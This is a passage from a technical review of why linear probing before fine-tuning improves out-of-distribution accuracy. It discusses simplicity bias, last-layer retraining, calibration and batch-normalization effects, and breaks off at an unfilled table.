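To control which cue was easy, Trivedi and colleagues joined each CIFAR-10 image and a handwritten MNIST digit into a single image. Each class had its own digit (2 for birds, for example), but the label always came from the CIFAR-10 image. In the three training sets, the digit matched the CIFAR-10 image's class 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. They then adapted a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with MoCo, and trained a network from scratch for comparison.

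The OOD tests replaced the CIFAR-10 images with STL10 images. In one test the digits still matched the image classes, and in the other they were random, so only about one in ten matched. A network that used only the digit would score close to 100% on the first test and 10% on the second.

OOD accuracy in percent, from Trivedi and colleagues, with matching digits first and random digits second:

| Method | 95% correlation in training | 99% | 100% |
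|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 91.6 / 79.1 | 93.9 / 78.6 | 95.1 / 77.0 |
| FT | 98.1 / 60.2 | 99.3 / 36.3 | 97.9 / 27.0 |
| LP-FT | 97.9 / 84.2 | 94.8 / 78.1 | 95.9 / 75.5 |
| Training from scratch | 91.2 / 18.2 | 96.0 / 12.0 | 94.4 / 10.6 |

FT relied heavily on the digits. With random digits, its accuracy fell by 38 points at 95% correlation and by 71 points at 100%. Linear probing (LP) lost only 12 to 18 points. LP-FT stayed close to LP. On random digits, it was five points more accurate than LP at 95% correlation and 0.5 and 1.5 points less accurate at the higher correlations. Those two deficits are small for averages over three seeds, and Trivedi and colleagues give no error bars for them.

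They conclude that some feature change helps unless the correlation is extreme, in which case it increases reliance on the digits. The size of the residual may explain why. If a network reads only the digit and gives the corresponding class a probability of 0.99, its residual has a length of about 0.01 when the digit matches the image and 1.41 when it does not. If 5% of the training examples are mismatched, they supply 88% of the total residual length. If 1% are mismatched, they supply 57%, and with perfect correlation there are no mismatched examples. Fine-tuning therefore has a strong signal for improving the features of the image at 95% correlation, but at 100% it can lower the loss just by relying more on the digit.

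The five-point gain at 95% does not show that LP-FT relied less on the digits than LP did. When random digits replaced matching ones, accuracy fell slightly more for LP-FT (13.7 points) than for LP (12.5 points). LP-FT was more accurate than LP in both conditions, by 6.4 points with matching digits and 5.1 with random ones. Better image features would produce this pattern without any reduction in simplicity bias.

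### What counts as a simple feature

The probe still relied on the photographs when the digits matched every training image, even though nothing in those data favored the photographs over the digits. A network trained from scratch on the same data learned almost nothing but the digits. The difference probably comes from the backbone. A probe can use only what is linearly readable from the backbone, and a network pretrained on photographs already separates birds from trucks quite well. When trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images without digits, Trivedi and colleagues' probe scored about 82% on STL10, so adding random digits lowered its accuracy by only three to five points.

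*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) supports the idea that fine-tuning builds on whatever is linearly readable in a language model beforehand. Mehri and Schütze assigned an arbitrary animal to each continent, such as a crab to Europe. They then fine-tuned all of a model's weights on examples such as Paris paired with "crab", without telling it the rule, and tested whether it also assigned the crab to Munich.

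Across 70 relations of this kind and eleven models, generalization correlated with how well a linear probe could read the original relation (here, the continent) from the pretrained model, at 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after controls for how well the model recalled the original facts, the number of examples and answers, and how often the subjects occur in pretraining text. The fine-tuned models' wrong answers also matched one of the probe's top three answers 21.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled those wrong answers among the subjects.

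This makes it plausible that a probe can identify the features fine-tuning will use well. The evidence about LP-FT is only indirect, because Mehri and Schütze did not compare probed with unprobed heads or test on shifted data, and their training examples did not set an easy cue against a harder one. The result is also correlational, so some other property of well-represented relations could help both the probe and fine-tuning.

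Relying on simple features can also improve robustness. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measure simplicity bias as a network's sensitivity to gradual variation across an image, divided by its sensitivity to fine detail. They raised this ratio in CLIP networks by making the activation functions smoother, then fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-50, the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.39 and accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 rose from 90.2% to 92.3%. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, their ResNets did best with a smaller increase in simplicity bias, and a vision transformer had its best average score when they lowered its simplicity bias.

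Chang and colleagues' simple features, such as the overall shape of an animal, vary gradually across an image and remain informative in new photographs, whereas the digits on the dominoes stop being informative as soon as the pairing changes. The simplicity-bias account therefore needs the condition that relying on an easy feature hurts OOD accuracy when that feature predicts the label only in the training data.

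### Whether the harder features survive

FT's failure on random digits has two possible causes. Fine-tuning may have damaged the backbone's image features, or the features may still be there while the head gives the digits too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied this question in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using networks trained normally, without a separate probing stage.

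They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, with 95% of the birds on a matching background. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same network's worst-class accuracy was 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on gray backgrounds from the start. When every training bird had a matching background, these accuracies were 38.4% with ordinary backgrounds and still 94% with gray ones. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its predictions often followed the background instead.

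As a remedy, they froze the backbone and trained a new head on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, where the task is to classify hair color, with gender as the misleading cue. On MultiNLI it rose from 65.9% to 74.7%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also ran their own dominoes test, with two classes and a smaller network without pretraining. Even when the original network got every example in the worst group wrong, a new head trained on balanced data could often recover the harder cue. At correlations of 95% and 99%, the new head did almost as well as a network trained on the harder half alone. At 100%, it still worked when the harder half was another digit or an item of clothing, but much less well when that half was a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck.

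These results count against a strong version of the gradient argument, in which a network never learns a harder feature if an easy one already fits most of the data. A few exceptions in the training set were enough for the harder feature to develop. The results also raise the possibility that some of the accuracy FT lost in Trivedi and colleagues' experiment was due to the final head and not the backbone. Refitting the head of the fully fine-tuned network on randomly paired dominoes would test this. If accuracy recovered to LP-FT's level, probing would be helping mainly by producing a better final head.

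The first stage of LP-FT might not find such a head even when retraining does, because that stage uses the original training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining improved on the original network when the held-out data had a better balance of groups than the training data, but not when the balance was the same. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that retraining works because held-out data have less tightly clustered features, which would lead to a better max-margin head.

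So the backbone can retain information about the harder cue, but a new head needs the right examples to use it, and even those do not always solve the problem. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, retrained the last layer on medical data and found that this could improve the worst group's accuracy while leaving the model susceptible to misleading cues.

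### Three modified probes

If the probe determines which features fine-tuning develops, a less biased probe should make LP-FT more robust. Trivedi and colleagues tried three ways of making the probe's task harder. Each changes only the first stage, so it adds little computation.

**Virtual adversarial training** penalizes a probe whose predictions change when its input features shift slightly. For each training example with features $h$, it finds the shift $u$, no longer than a fixed limit $\epsilon$, that changes the predicted probabilities most. The probe then minimizes

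$$-\log p_y(h) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(h)\,\|\,p(h+u)\big)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

**Uncertainty-driven perturbation** also shifts the features by at most $\epsilon$, but uses the shift that makes the probe least certain, as measured by the entropy $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$. The probe trains on the shifted features.

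**Averaged sparse probes** are 5, 10 or 20 probes trained together, each using only some of the features. Their average becomes the starting head. The aim is to combine several decision rules so that no single simple feature dominates.

On the dominoes, all three methods raised LP-FT's accuracy with random digits by at least two points at every correlation. The first two helped less when applied during fine-tuning instead of probing, by up to four points for uncertainty-driven perturbation. This supports the claim that the starting head matters, since the same intervention helps more before the backbone starts to change.

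The results on real images are less impressive. The table gives ID and OOD accuracy from Trivedi and colleagues, in percent. The OOD figure for CIFAR-10 is the average of the accuracies on STL10 and CIFAR-10.1.

| Method | Living-17 | DomainNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 95.2 / 71.7 | 76.1 / 45.2 | 95.4 / 87.5 |
| Plain LP-FT | 96.4 / 82.6 | 89.9 / 79.9 | 94.4 / 86.8 |
| LP-FT, virtual adversarial training | 96.5 / 82.5 | 90.5 / 80.1 | 96.1 / 89.0 |
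| LP-FT, uncertainty-driven perturbation | 96.4 / 82.7 | 90.3 / 79.7 | 94.4 / 88.5 |
| LP-FT, averaged sparse probes | 96.1 / 81.6 | 90.5 / 80.1 | 94.7 / 88.9 |

On Living-17 and DomainNet, no modified probe raised OOD accuracy by more than about 0.2 points, and averaging the sparse probes lowered it by a point on Living-17. The modified probes clearly helped only on CIFAR-10, where the gain was 1.7 to 2.2 points. This gain did not depend on careful tuning, because every perturbation size and number of averaged probes that Trivedi and colleagues tried gave at least 1.5 points. Virtual adversarial training also raised LP-FT's accuracy on a standard set of corrupted images from 69.2% to 74.4%, but this only matched FT.

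The modified probes changed the features about as much as plain LP-FT did. On CIFAR-10, for example, similarity to the pretrained features (CKA) was 0.78 to 0.79 with every probe. Trivedi and colleagues infer that reduced distortion alone cannot explain the extra accuracy. This is their best evidence from real images that something other than the amount of feature change matters. However, they did not measure which cues the CIFAR-10 networks used, so the connection to simplicity bias depends on the dominoes experiments.

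A softer starting head could also explain the gain. All three modified probes were slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10's ID test data than the plain one, scoring 89.8% to 90.5% compared with 91.4%. They may have left more useful error for fine-tuning to correct, as the smoothed labels did in Ren and colleagues' experiments. The similar amount of feature change doesn't particularly support this explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because the updates could differ in direction.

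The theoretical case for the two perturbation methods is also uncertain. Trivedi and colleagues argue that training on perturbed features encourages a large margin and that a large margin requires complex features. For a linear score $w^\top h$, the most damaging shift of $h$ with length $\epsilon$ changes the score by $\epsilon\|w\|$, so resistance to such shifts favors small weights. But Holstege and colleagues show that this preference draws a probe toward high-variance features. The perturbations therefore probably helped on the dominoes for some other reason.

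### One mechanism or two

A skeptic could say that low simplicity bias is only a consequence of preserved features. LP leaves the image features intact and relies on the digits least. LP-FT usually changes the features a little and relies on the digits slightly more, while FT changes the features most and relies on the digits most. On this reading, the dominoes are an example of feature distortion.

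Trivedi and colleagues call their account "complementary" to feature distortion and recommend that adaptation methods limit both problems. The update equation is consistent with this, since the same head determines how much the residual changes the backbone and which features it changes. A random head protects against neither problem, while a good probe makes the update smaller and directs it through features that were useful before fine-tuning.

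Still, each account explains a result that the other cannot. In the two-input linear example of feature distortion, FT makes errors on the unseen axis even though the training data contain no misleading cue, so simplicity bias cannot explain them. In the dominoes experiment, FT's accuracy with random digits fell from 60% to 27% as the digits became more reliable during training. Kumar and colleagues' theory cannot predict that decline, because it assumes a single correct rule for ID and OOD inputs and includes no competing cue.

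## Calibration: cause, by-product or separate outcome

Probing and fine-tuning affect a network's confidence as well as its accuracy. In a well-calibrated network, about 70% of the predictions made with 70% confidence are correct. Better calibration could be part of the reason LP-FT is more accurate, a result of the higher accuracy, or a separate outcome.

### Two measures of calibration

A prediction's confidence is the probability of its top class. To measure calibration, researchers sort the test predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. With $N$ predictions and bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by bin size, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap:

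$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|, \qquad \text{MCE} = \max_m \big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a network classifies 100 animal photographs:

| Average confidence | Photographs | Correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 (90%) | 5 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 5 |
| 55% | 10 | 3 (30%) | 25 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7%, and the MCE is 25%. If the network got one more photograph right in the smallest bin, the MCE would drop to 15% but the ECE only to 6%. The MCE can therefore depend on a handful of examples.

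Both measures ignore the direction of the error, so *LiST* (2026) describes a signed version that separates overconfidence from underconfidence. In the example, confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so the ECE equals the average confidence minus the overall accuracy, 85% − 78%.

### Why rescaling cannot change accuracy

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found to be the simplest method and often the most effective. It divides every score by one positive constant $T$ before the softmax:

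$$p = \text{softmax}\big(f(x)/T\big)$$

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant $T$, which the user chooses on held-out data after training. Tomihari and Sato point out that this is the same as dividing the head's weights and bias by $T$.

In the bear example, $T = 2$ changes the probabilities of bear, cat and ape from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The order of the scores stays the same for every input, ID or OOD, so the scale of a finished model's scores cannot explain why LP-FT is more accurate than FT. Higher accuracy can improve calibration, however, because a network that makes fewer mistakes at the same confidence is less overconfident.

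### Confidence before fine-tuning

Rescaling the head before fine-tuning is different because confidence on the training examples determines the residual. Suppose the probed network classifies two photographs of sloth bears. It gives "bear" 0.7, "cat" 0.2 and "ape" 0.1 for the first, but wrongly gives "cat" 0.7 and "bear" 0.2 for the second. The residuals have lengths of 0.37 and 1.07, so the mistake's residual is about three times as long as the correct prediction's. If we double the head's weights and bias, the lengths become 0.12 and 1.30, and the ratio rises to about eleven. Both heads make the same predictions, but fine-tuning would change the backbone differently.

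Starting confidence can therefore affect final accuracy, but only through the residual and the head norm, which the initial-error and head-norm accounts already cover. Calibration error does not appear in the update equation. A probe that is 70% confident on every example and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but leaves a large residual, while one that has memorized its training set leaves almost no residual, even if it is badly calibrated on new data. Ren and colleagues got small ID gains from smoothing the labels during probing, which is evidence that starting confidence matters but does not show that calibration matters.

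A probe can have a large head without being overconfident. Training the head also sets its scale, so a probe that reaches the minimum of its training loss has the best temperature for the training data. The weight penalty that Tomihari and Sato used makes the probe slightly underconfident on that data. The probe becomes overconfident on new data if it fits that data less well than the training data.

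### A head 40 times larger, with almost the same error

Tomihari and Sato measured calibration on the two-class RTE task. They used 15 bins and fitted the temperature on validation data. Errors are in percent:

| Method | Head norm | ECE | ECE, rescaled | MCE | MCE, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 0.78 | 21.16 | 5.13 | 53.11 | 25.87 |
| LP-FT | 31.0 | 21.72 | 5.48 | 63.95 | 13.94 |
| LoRA | 1.21 | 11.92 | 6.17 | 25.04 | 13.75 |
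| LoRA after probing | 31.0 | 18.14 | 5.72 | 40.46 | 18.82 |

(Another of their tables gives a norm of 28.6 for the probed head.)

LP-FT's head was 40 times larger than FT's, but its ECE was only half a point higher. One reason is that FT was already close to the highest ECE it could have, so a larger head could not raise it much further. Average accuracy on RTE was 74.7% for FT and 76.8% for LP-FT, so complete certainty about every answer would give an ECE of 25.3% for FT and 23.2% for LP-FT. If nearly all bins were overconfident, average confidence was roughly accuracy plus ECE, or about 96% for FT and 98% for LP-FT.

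FT could become this confident with a small head because the scores depend on the features as well as the head. In a two-class task, 96% confidence requires a difference of about 3.2 between the scores. If the two rows of FT's head are roughly at right angles, as random rows usually are, moving the features about 4 units in the right direction is enough to produce that difference. FT moved them by 21 units on RTE. LP-FT moved them by only 3.3, but its predictions were also nearly certain because its head was larger.

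The LoRA results show more clearly that a probed head can hurt calibration. Confidence was lower with LoRA alone, at about 85% by the same calculation, so it had more room to rise. Starting from the probed head raised LoRA's ECE by six points, although accuracy also rose slightly.

A highly confident model is well calibrated if its accuracy is equally high. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa model averaged 96% confidence on SNLI, a sentence-inference task like RTE, and had an ECE of 1.8%. LoRA was less confident, at 80%, but had an ECE of 14.9%.

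Temperature scaling removed about three quarters of the ECE for both FT and LP-FT on RTE. It reduced MCE, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, by 50 points for LP-FT and 27 for FT. Tomihari and Sato take this difference as a sign that large heads cause large deviations, but the evidence is weak because the test set has only 277 examples. Confidence in a two-class task cannot fall below 50%, so at most eight of the 15 bins contain any examples, and near-certain predictions are concentrated in the top one. A single wrong answer with 64% confidence, alone in its bin, would produce a gap of 64 points.

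### Calibration on the image tasks

Trivedi and colleagues measured calibration with a root-mean-square error, which gives large gaps more weight because it squares the gaps before averaging them. In the 100-photograph example it is 9.2%. The table shows their scores converted to errors in percent, so lower is better. The corrupted images are ID test images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

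| Test data | LP | FT | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, ID | 6.9 | 11.3 | 2.2 |
| Living-17, corrupted | 13.1 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Living-17, OOD | 8.8 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ID | 4.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 17.0 | 16.4 | 21.5 |
| CIFAR-10, OOD | 13.0 | 7.7 | 11.4 |
| DomainNet, ID | 3.6 | 16.3 | 4.3 |
| DomainNet, corrupted | 7.4 or 9.6 | 27.7 | 15.6 |
| DomainNet, OOD | 7.4 or 9.9 | 36.2 | 11.0 |

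(Two tables in the paper give different values for LP on DomainNet, but LP comes out ahead either way.)

No method was the best calibrated in every setting. On Living-17, LP-FT was the best calibrated on ID and corrupted images but the worst on OOD images. On CIFAR-10, it was the worst calibrated on ID and corrupted images, and on DomainNet it was far better calibrated than FT but worse than LP. Averaged over the three tasks, FT ranked best for OOD calibration, although it usually had the lowest OOD accuracy.

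Living-17 is the clearest case of higher accuracy with worse calibration. On unfamiliar species, LP-FT was 11 points more accurate than FT, but its calibration error was nearly twice as large, so whatever preserved its accuracy did not also improve its calibration.

In the simplicity-bias experiments, all three modified probes raised LP-FT's OOD calibration error on DomainNet from 11.0% to between 17.5% and 24.8%, while barely changing its OOD accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they lowered the error from 11.4% to about 8% and also raised accuracy. The same changes to the starting head can therefore change calibration substantially in either direction, with or without a change in accuracy.

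These figures do not show how much of each error comes from the overall scale of the scores. Temperature scaling would help because it removes a confounder that can hide differences between models, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains.

### CLIP on shifted versions of ImageNet

Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023) make a direct comparison with temperature scaling in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted datasets, including sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual poses. Their FT baseline trains the whole network for ten epochs, starting from a head built from CLIP's text descriptions of the classes, which is already a useful classifier. Their LP-FT starts from a random head, probes for five epochs and then trains the whole network for five. The comparison therefore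 does not isolate the effect of probing.

Average OOD accuracy and ECE in percent:

| Network and adjustment | FT | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 57.5 / 21.9 | 59.9 / 14.7 |
| ViT-B/16, temperature scaling | 57.5 / 12.6 | 59.9 / 9.8 |
| ViT-B/16, weights averaged with original CLIP | 62.4 / 12.1 | 61.6 / 14.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 42.0 / 28.0 | 41.6 / 32.7 |

With the ViT-B/16 vision transformer, LP-FT was more accurate and much better calibrated than FT. If overconfidence accounts for nearly all of the ECE, average confidence was about 79% for FT and 75% for LP-FT, so about a third of LP-FT's seven-point advantage in ECE came from higher accuracy and the rest from lower confidence. Temperature scaling, fitted on ImageNet itself, reduced the ECE advantage to 2.8 points, close to the 2.4-point difference in accuracy.

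*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) similarly links changes in calibration to a mismatch between how much fine-tuning shifts the scores and how much it changes accuracy.

LP-FT's advantage is inconsistent. With a ResNet-50, it was slightly less accurate than FT and clearly worse calibrated. FT also did better on both measures after each fine-tuned network's weights were averaged with the original CLIP weights. For the larger ViT-L/14, two tables in the paper swap the results for FT and LP-FT, so it is unclear which did better. LP-FT's accuracy with ViT-B/16 is also uncertain, because its average on four of the five shifted datasets is 61.3% in one table and 59.4% in another, compared with 58.7% for FT.

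In each of these comparisons without temperature scaling, the method with higher OOD accuracy also had the lower ECE, whichever ViT-L/14 table is correct. This is the opposite of the Living-17 result. The two groups used different tasks and error measures, so neither pattern is a general rule.

More recent work on calibrating CLIP under shift includes methods for prompt tuning, which learns part of the text prompt. For example, *M-PFT* (2026) reduces average ECE on classes seen during tuning from 3.9% for untuned CLIP to 2.0%, across four shifted ImageNet datasets. It compares its method with untuned CLIP and other calibration methods, but not with LP-FT.

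### Whether accuracy and confidence need the same explanation

A standard formula separates the two. In a two-class problem, let $h$ be the predicted probability of class 1, let $y$ be 1 or 0 according to the correct class, and let $c$ be how often class 1 is correct among inputs with the same prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(h-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[c(1-c)\big]}_{\text{separation}}$$

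The calibration term is zero when every predicted probability matches the observed frequency. The separation term is small when the predictions sort inputs into groups that belong almost entirely to one class. Temperature scaling changes $h$ but keeps the groups the same, so it can change only the calibration term. Better features can reduce the separation term without improving calibration.

Oh and colleagues argue for a closer connection. They prove that the same quantity is an upper bound on both OOD calibration error and OOD squared error, after an adjustment for how close the observed frequencies are to 0 or 1. The quantity includes the ID calibration error and the term $d/\sigma_{\min}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix. But they first rescale every feature to variance 1, so $\sigma_{\min}$ cannot exceed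 1 and the term is at least $d$, while neither error can exceed 1. The bound therefore holds for any network and cannot show that the two errors rise and fall together.

Their experiments are more informative. Across 111 small networks trained on artificial data, the main terms of the limit correlated strongly with both OOD errors. On ImageNet, they compared two ways of softening the training labels for CLIP. Ordinary label smoothing lowered OOD ECE from 18.0% to 12.6% but barely changed OOD accuracy (59.5% to 59.6%). Self-distillation, which trains the network partly to match a slowly updated average of itself, lowered ECE to 7.9% and raised accuracy to 62.6%. One intervention can therefore improve both calibration and accuracy, but better calibration does not by itself raise accuracy.

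Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found a similar separation across eight tasks, including Living-17, Entity-30 and DomainNet. For networks trained from scratch on Living-17 and Entity-30, combining label smoothing with a penalty on overconfident predictions gave half the ECE of ordinary cross-entropy and similar accuracy. On several tasks, methods that improved calibration on shifted data made it worse on ID data. LP-FT's results on Living-17 show the opposite trade-off, with excellent ID calibration but poor OOD calibration.

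Explaining LP-FT's accuracy requires showing why the correct class more often gets the highest score on shifted data. Feature distortion and simplicity bias both address this. Explaining its calibration also requires accounting for the size of the scores, which depends on the head norm, the features and how long training continues after most answers are right. Preserved features could help with both accuracy and calibration, but they do not alone determine how confident the final network will be.

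## Training choices that could produce the same gain

All five explanations concern how a probed head affects fine-tuning, but LP-FT usually differs from FT in more than its starting head. Its second stage tends to use a lower learning rate, and in networks with batch normalization it usually keeps the normalization statistics frozen. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues also trained the backbone for fewer epochs under LP-FT and left out data augmentation. Judging by their averages, the four ImageNet tests account for about half of LP-FT's ten-point OOD gain over FT, so these extra differences could matter a lot.

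### Learning rates

On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 for FT, and 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001 for the second stage of LP-FT, so the two ranges share only 0.0001. They chose the lower range for LP-FT because smaller rates had given it the best ID validation accuracy on the other datasets. They report that the comparisons were not particularly sensitive to the learning rate.

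The difference in learning rates is far larger in Trivedi and colleagues' DomainNet experiments, which used 0.0003 for FT and 0.0000003 for LP-FT, a thousandfold gap. They write that small learning rates (0.0000003 and 0.00001) and frozen batch normalization were necessary for acceptable LP-FT results. Fine-tuning after linear probing had little effect on OOD accuracy at the lowest rate, with 79.9% for LP-FT and 80.1% for LP.

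On CIFAR-10, they list a single learning rate, 0.00001, for training the whole network, and LP-FT had no clear advantage. FT was ahead on one of the two OOD tests (89.6% to 87.8%) and slightly behind on the other (85.5% to 85.8%). Kumar and colleagues, using the same kind of backbone, had found that LP-FT led by eight points on STL. A low learning rate may have protected FT's features too, although the two groups' training setups could differ in other ways.

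The effect of the learning rate is not entirely separate from that of the head, however. A random head starts far from a good solution, and a very low rate would leave it almost untrained. Choosing the rate by ID validation therefore tends to give FT a higher rate, which makes the backbone take large steps too. Probing first makes a low rate usable, so the low rate could be part of how probing helps, and the head and the learning rate could both explain the gain.

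In the linear theory, lowering the learning rate would not eliminate full fine-tuning's out-of-distribution error. The theory uses gradient flow, which already takes vanishingly small steps, and fine-tuning from a random or zero head still has this error throughout training. Real training takes large, noisy steps, so a high learning rate could add damage that the theory doesn't account for.

There is good evidence that a smaller learning rate does not fully explain why features change less under LP-FT than under FT. Tomihari and Sato list it as one of three reasons, alongside the head norm and the smaller residual. But on RTE, BoolQ and MRPC, where both methods used the same rate, features moved far less under LP-FT, even though it took two to four times as many steps because its batches had 8 examples instead of 16 or 32. They don't compare OOD accuracy at matched learning rates. When they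 trained on Amazon reviews, LP-FT's rate was a tenth of FT's, which might account for its OOD gains of about one point.

### Stopping point, compute and augmentation

FT still trailed LP when Kumar and colleagues chose learning rates and stopping points on OOD data, which is evidence against the explanation that FT stops at the wrong time. The table shows this result for each test set and adds their original LP-FT results, for which they made these choices on ID data alone. This gives FT an unfair advantage over LP-FT. All figures are OOD accuracy in percent.

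| Test set | FT, selected on ID data | FT, selected on OOD data | LP, selected on OOD data | LP-FT, selected on ID data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| STL | 82.4 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 90.7 |
| Entity-30 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 69.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet | 55.5 | 59.4 | 79.9 | 80.7 |
| FMoW | 32.0 | 40.2 | 37.1 | 36.8 |
| Average of all ten OOD tests | 59.3 | 61.3 | 67.1 | 68.9 |

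Even with this advantage, FT trails LP-FT by 7.6 points on average, so neither a better stopping point nor a better learning rate closes the average gap within the range of rates tried. FT overtakes LP-FT only on Entity-30 and FMoW. On FMoW, better selection improves FT by eight points, more than LP-FT's original lead of about five.

They also selected all three methods on OOD data for one network, a CLIP vision transformer on Living-17. LP-FT scored 87.9%, LP 88.3% and FT 84.4%. LP-FT's lead over FT shrank from 4.6 points to 3.5.

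Among CIFAR-10 checkpoints with equal ID accuracy, LP-FT still scored eight points higher than FT on STL, which is further evidence against the stopping point as the explanation. In plots of OOD against ID accuracy on Living-17, LP-FT was above FT for all three backbones tested. But checkpoints with equal ID accuracy can still come from runs that used different learning rates and handled batch normalization differently.

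Extra compute is an unlikely explanation. On Living-17, both methods trained the full network for 20 epochs, and LP-FT's only extra work was a logistic regression. On ImageNet, FT ran for ten epochs, while LP-FT ran for five epochs of probing and five of fine-tuning, so LP-FT's backbone trained for only half as long. With a tenfold lower learning rate as well, the backbone would move only about a twentieth as far, if the gradients were the same size and direction.

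Augmentation is the easiest of these to dismiss. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues used randomly cropped and flipped images for FT but plain ones for LP and LP-FT. When they also tried FT on plain images, it did worse on both ID and OOD data, so augmentation was, if anything, helping FT.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization is harder to dismiss. A batch-normalization layer rescales each channel of a network's internal activations. For an activation $z$, it computes

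$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In training mode, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the current batch of images. In test mode, they are running averages stored during earlier training.

Ha, Jeong and Lee (2023) point out in *Domain-Aware Fine-Tuning* that FT normally runs the batch normalization layers in training mode, while LP-FT runs them in test mode. Trivedi and colleagues also froze these layers for LP-FT, and say they were following the 2022 study. So the usual comparison on a ResNet changes both the head and the normalization.

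Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 during pretraining, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. On the new task's images, its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2. In test mode, an activation of 5 becomes (5 − 2)/1 = 3. In training mode, it becomes (5 − 3)/2 = 1, which is two thirds lower even though no weight has changed.

Neither a good head nor a low learning rate can prevent this change in the features, because it happens before the first gradient step. Even at a learning rate of zero, passing the new images through the network in training mode would update the stored batch-norm averages and so change the features at test time. Probing may even make the switch to training mode more disruptive, since the head was trained on test-mode features. This could be why Trivedi and colleagues found that LP-FT needed frozen layers.

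Ha and colleagues argue that gradients can explode when the statistics are frozen, unless the learning rate is very small. Batch statistics rescale activations that grow, whereas frozen ones let the growth build up. In a plain chain of 50 layers, growth of 5% per layer would multiply the final activations by more than eleven. Frozen statistics and low learning rates therefore tend to be used together, which makes it difficult to tell which of them helped.

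*Key Design Choices for Double-Transfer in Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) compares fine-tuning with linear probing across 74 pairs of training and test domains. On some pairs, fine-tuning badly reduced the OOD performance of networks with batch normalization. Networks with layer normalization, which normalizes each example separately, were more stable.

The Living-17 results with CLIP backbones fit this pattern. LP-FT beat FT by 9.7 points with a ResNet-50, which has batch normalization, and by 4.6 points with a vision transformer, which has layer normalization. The networks differ in many other ways, so the extra five points may have another cause. Batch normalization also cannot explain the transformer's 4.6 points or the ImageNet results, which also came from a vision transformer.

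### Domain-aware fine-tuning

Ha and colleagues' remedy is to convert the layers before training. They measure each channel's mean $M_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$ on the new task's images, and use them to replace the stored values $M_s$ and $\Sigma_s$. They then adjust the learned weights to cancel the effect:

$$\gamma_t = \gamma_s\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_t+\epsilon}{\Sigma_s+\epsilon}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_s + \gamma_s\,\frac{M_t - M_s}{\sqrt{\Sigma_s+\epsilon}}$$

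In the example, this gives $\gamma_t = 2$ and $\beta_t = 1$, and the activation of 5 becomes 2 × (5 − 3)/2 + 1 = 3, as before. The converted network computes the same function in test mode, but switching to training mode now changes very little.

The full method, DAFT, also starts the head at zero and tunes separate learning rates for the head and backbone. It trains both in one stage, without linear probing first.

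The group tested the parts separately on networks trained on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-50s from MoCo, CLIP and SwAV (another pretraining method that needs no labels). These are the OOD accuracies on STL, in percent:

| Method | MoCo | CLIP | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|
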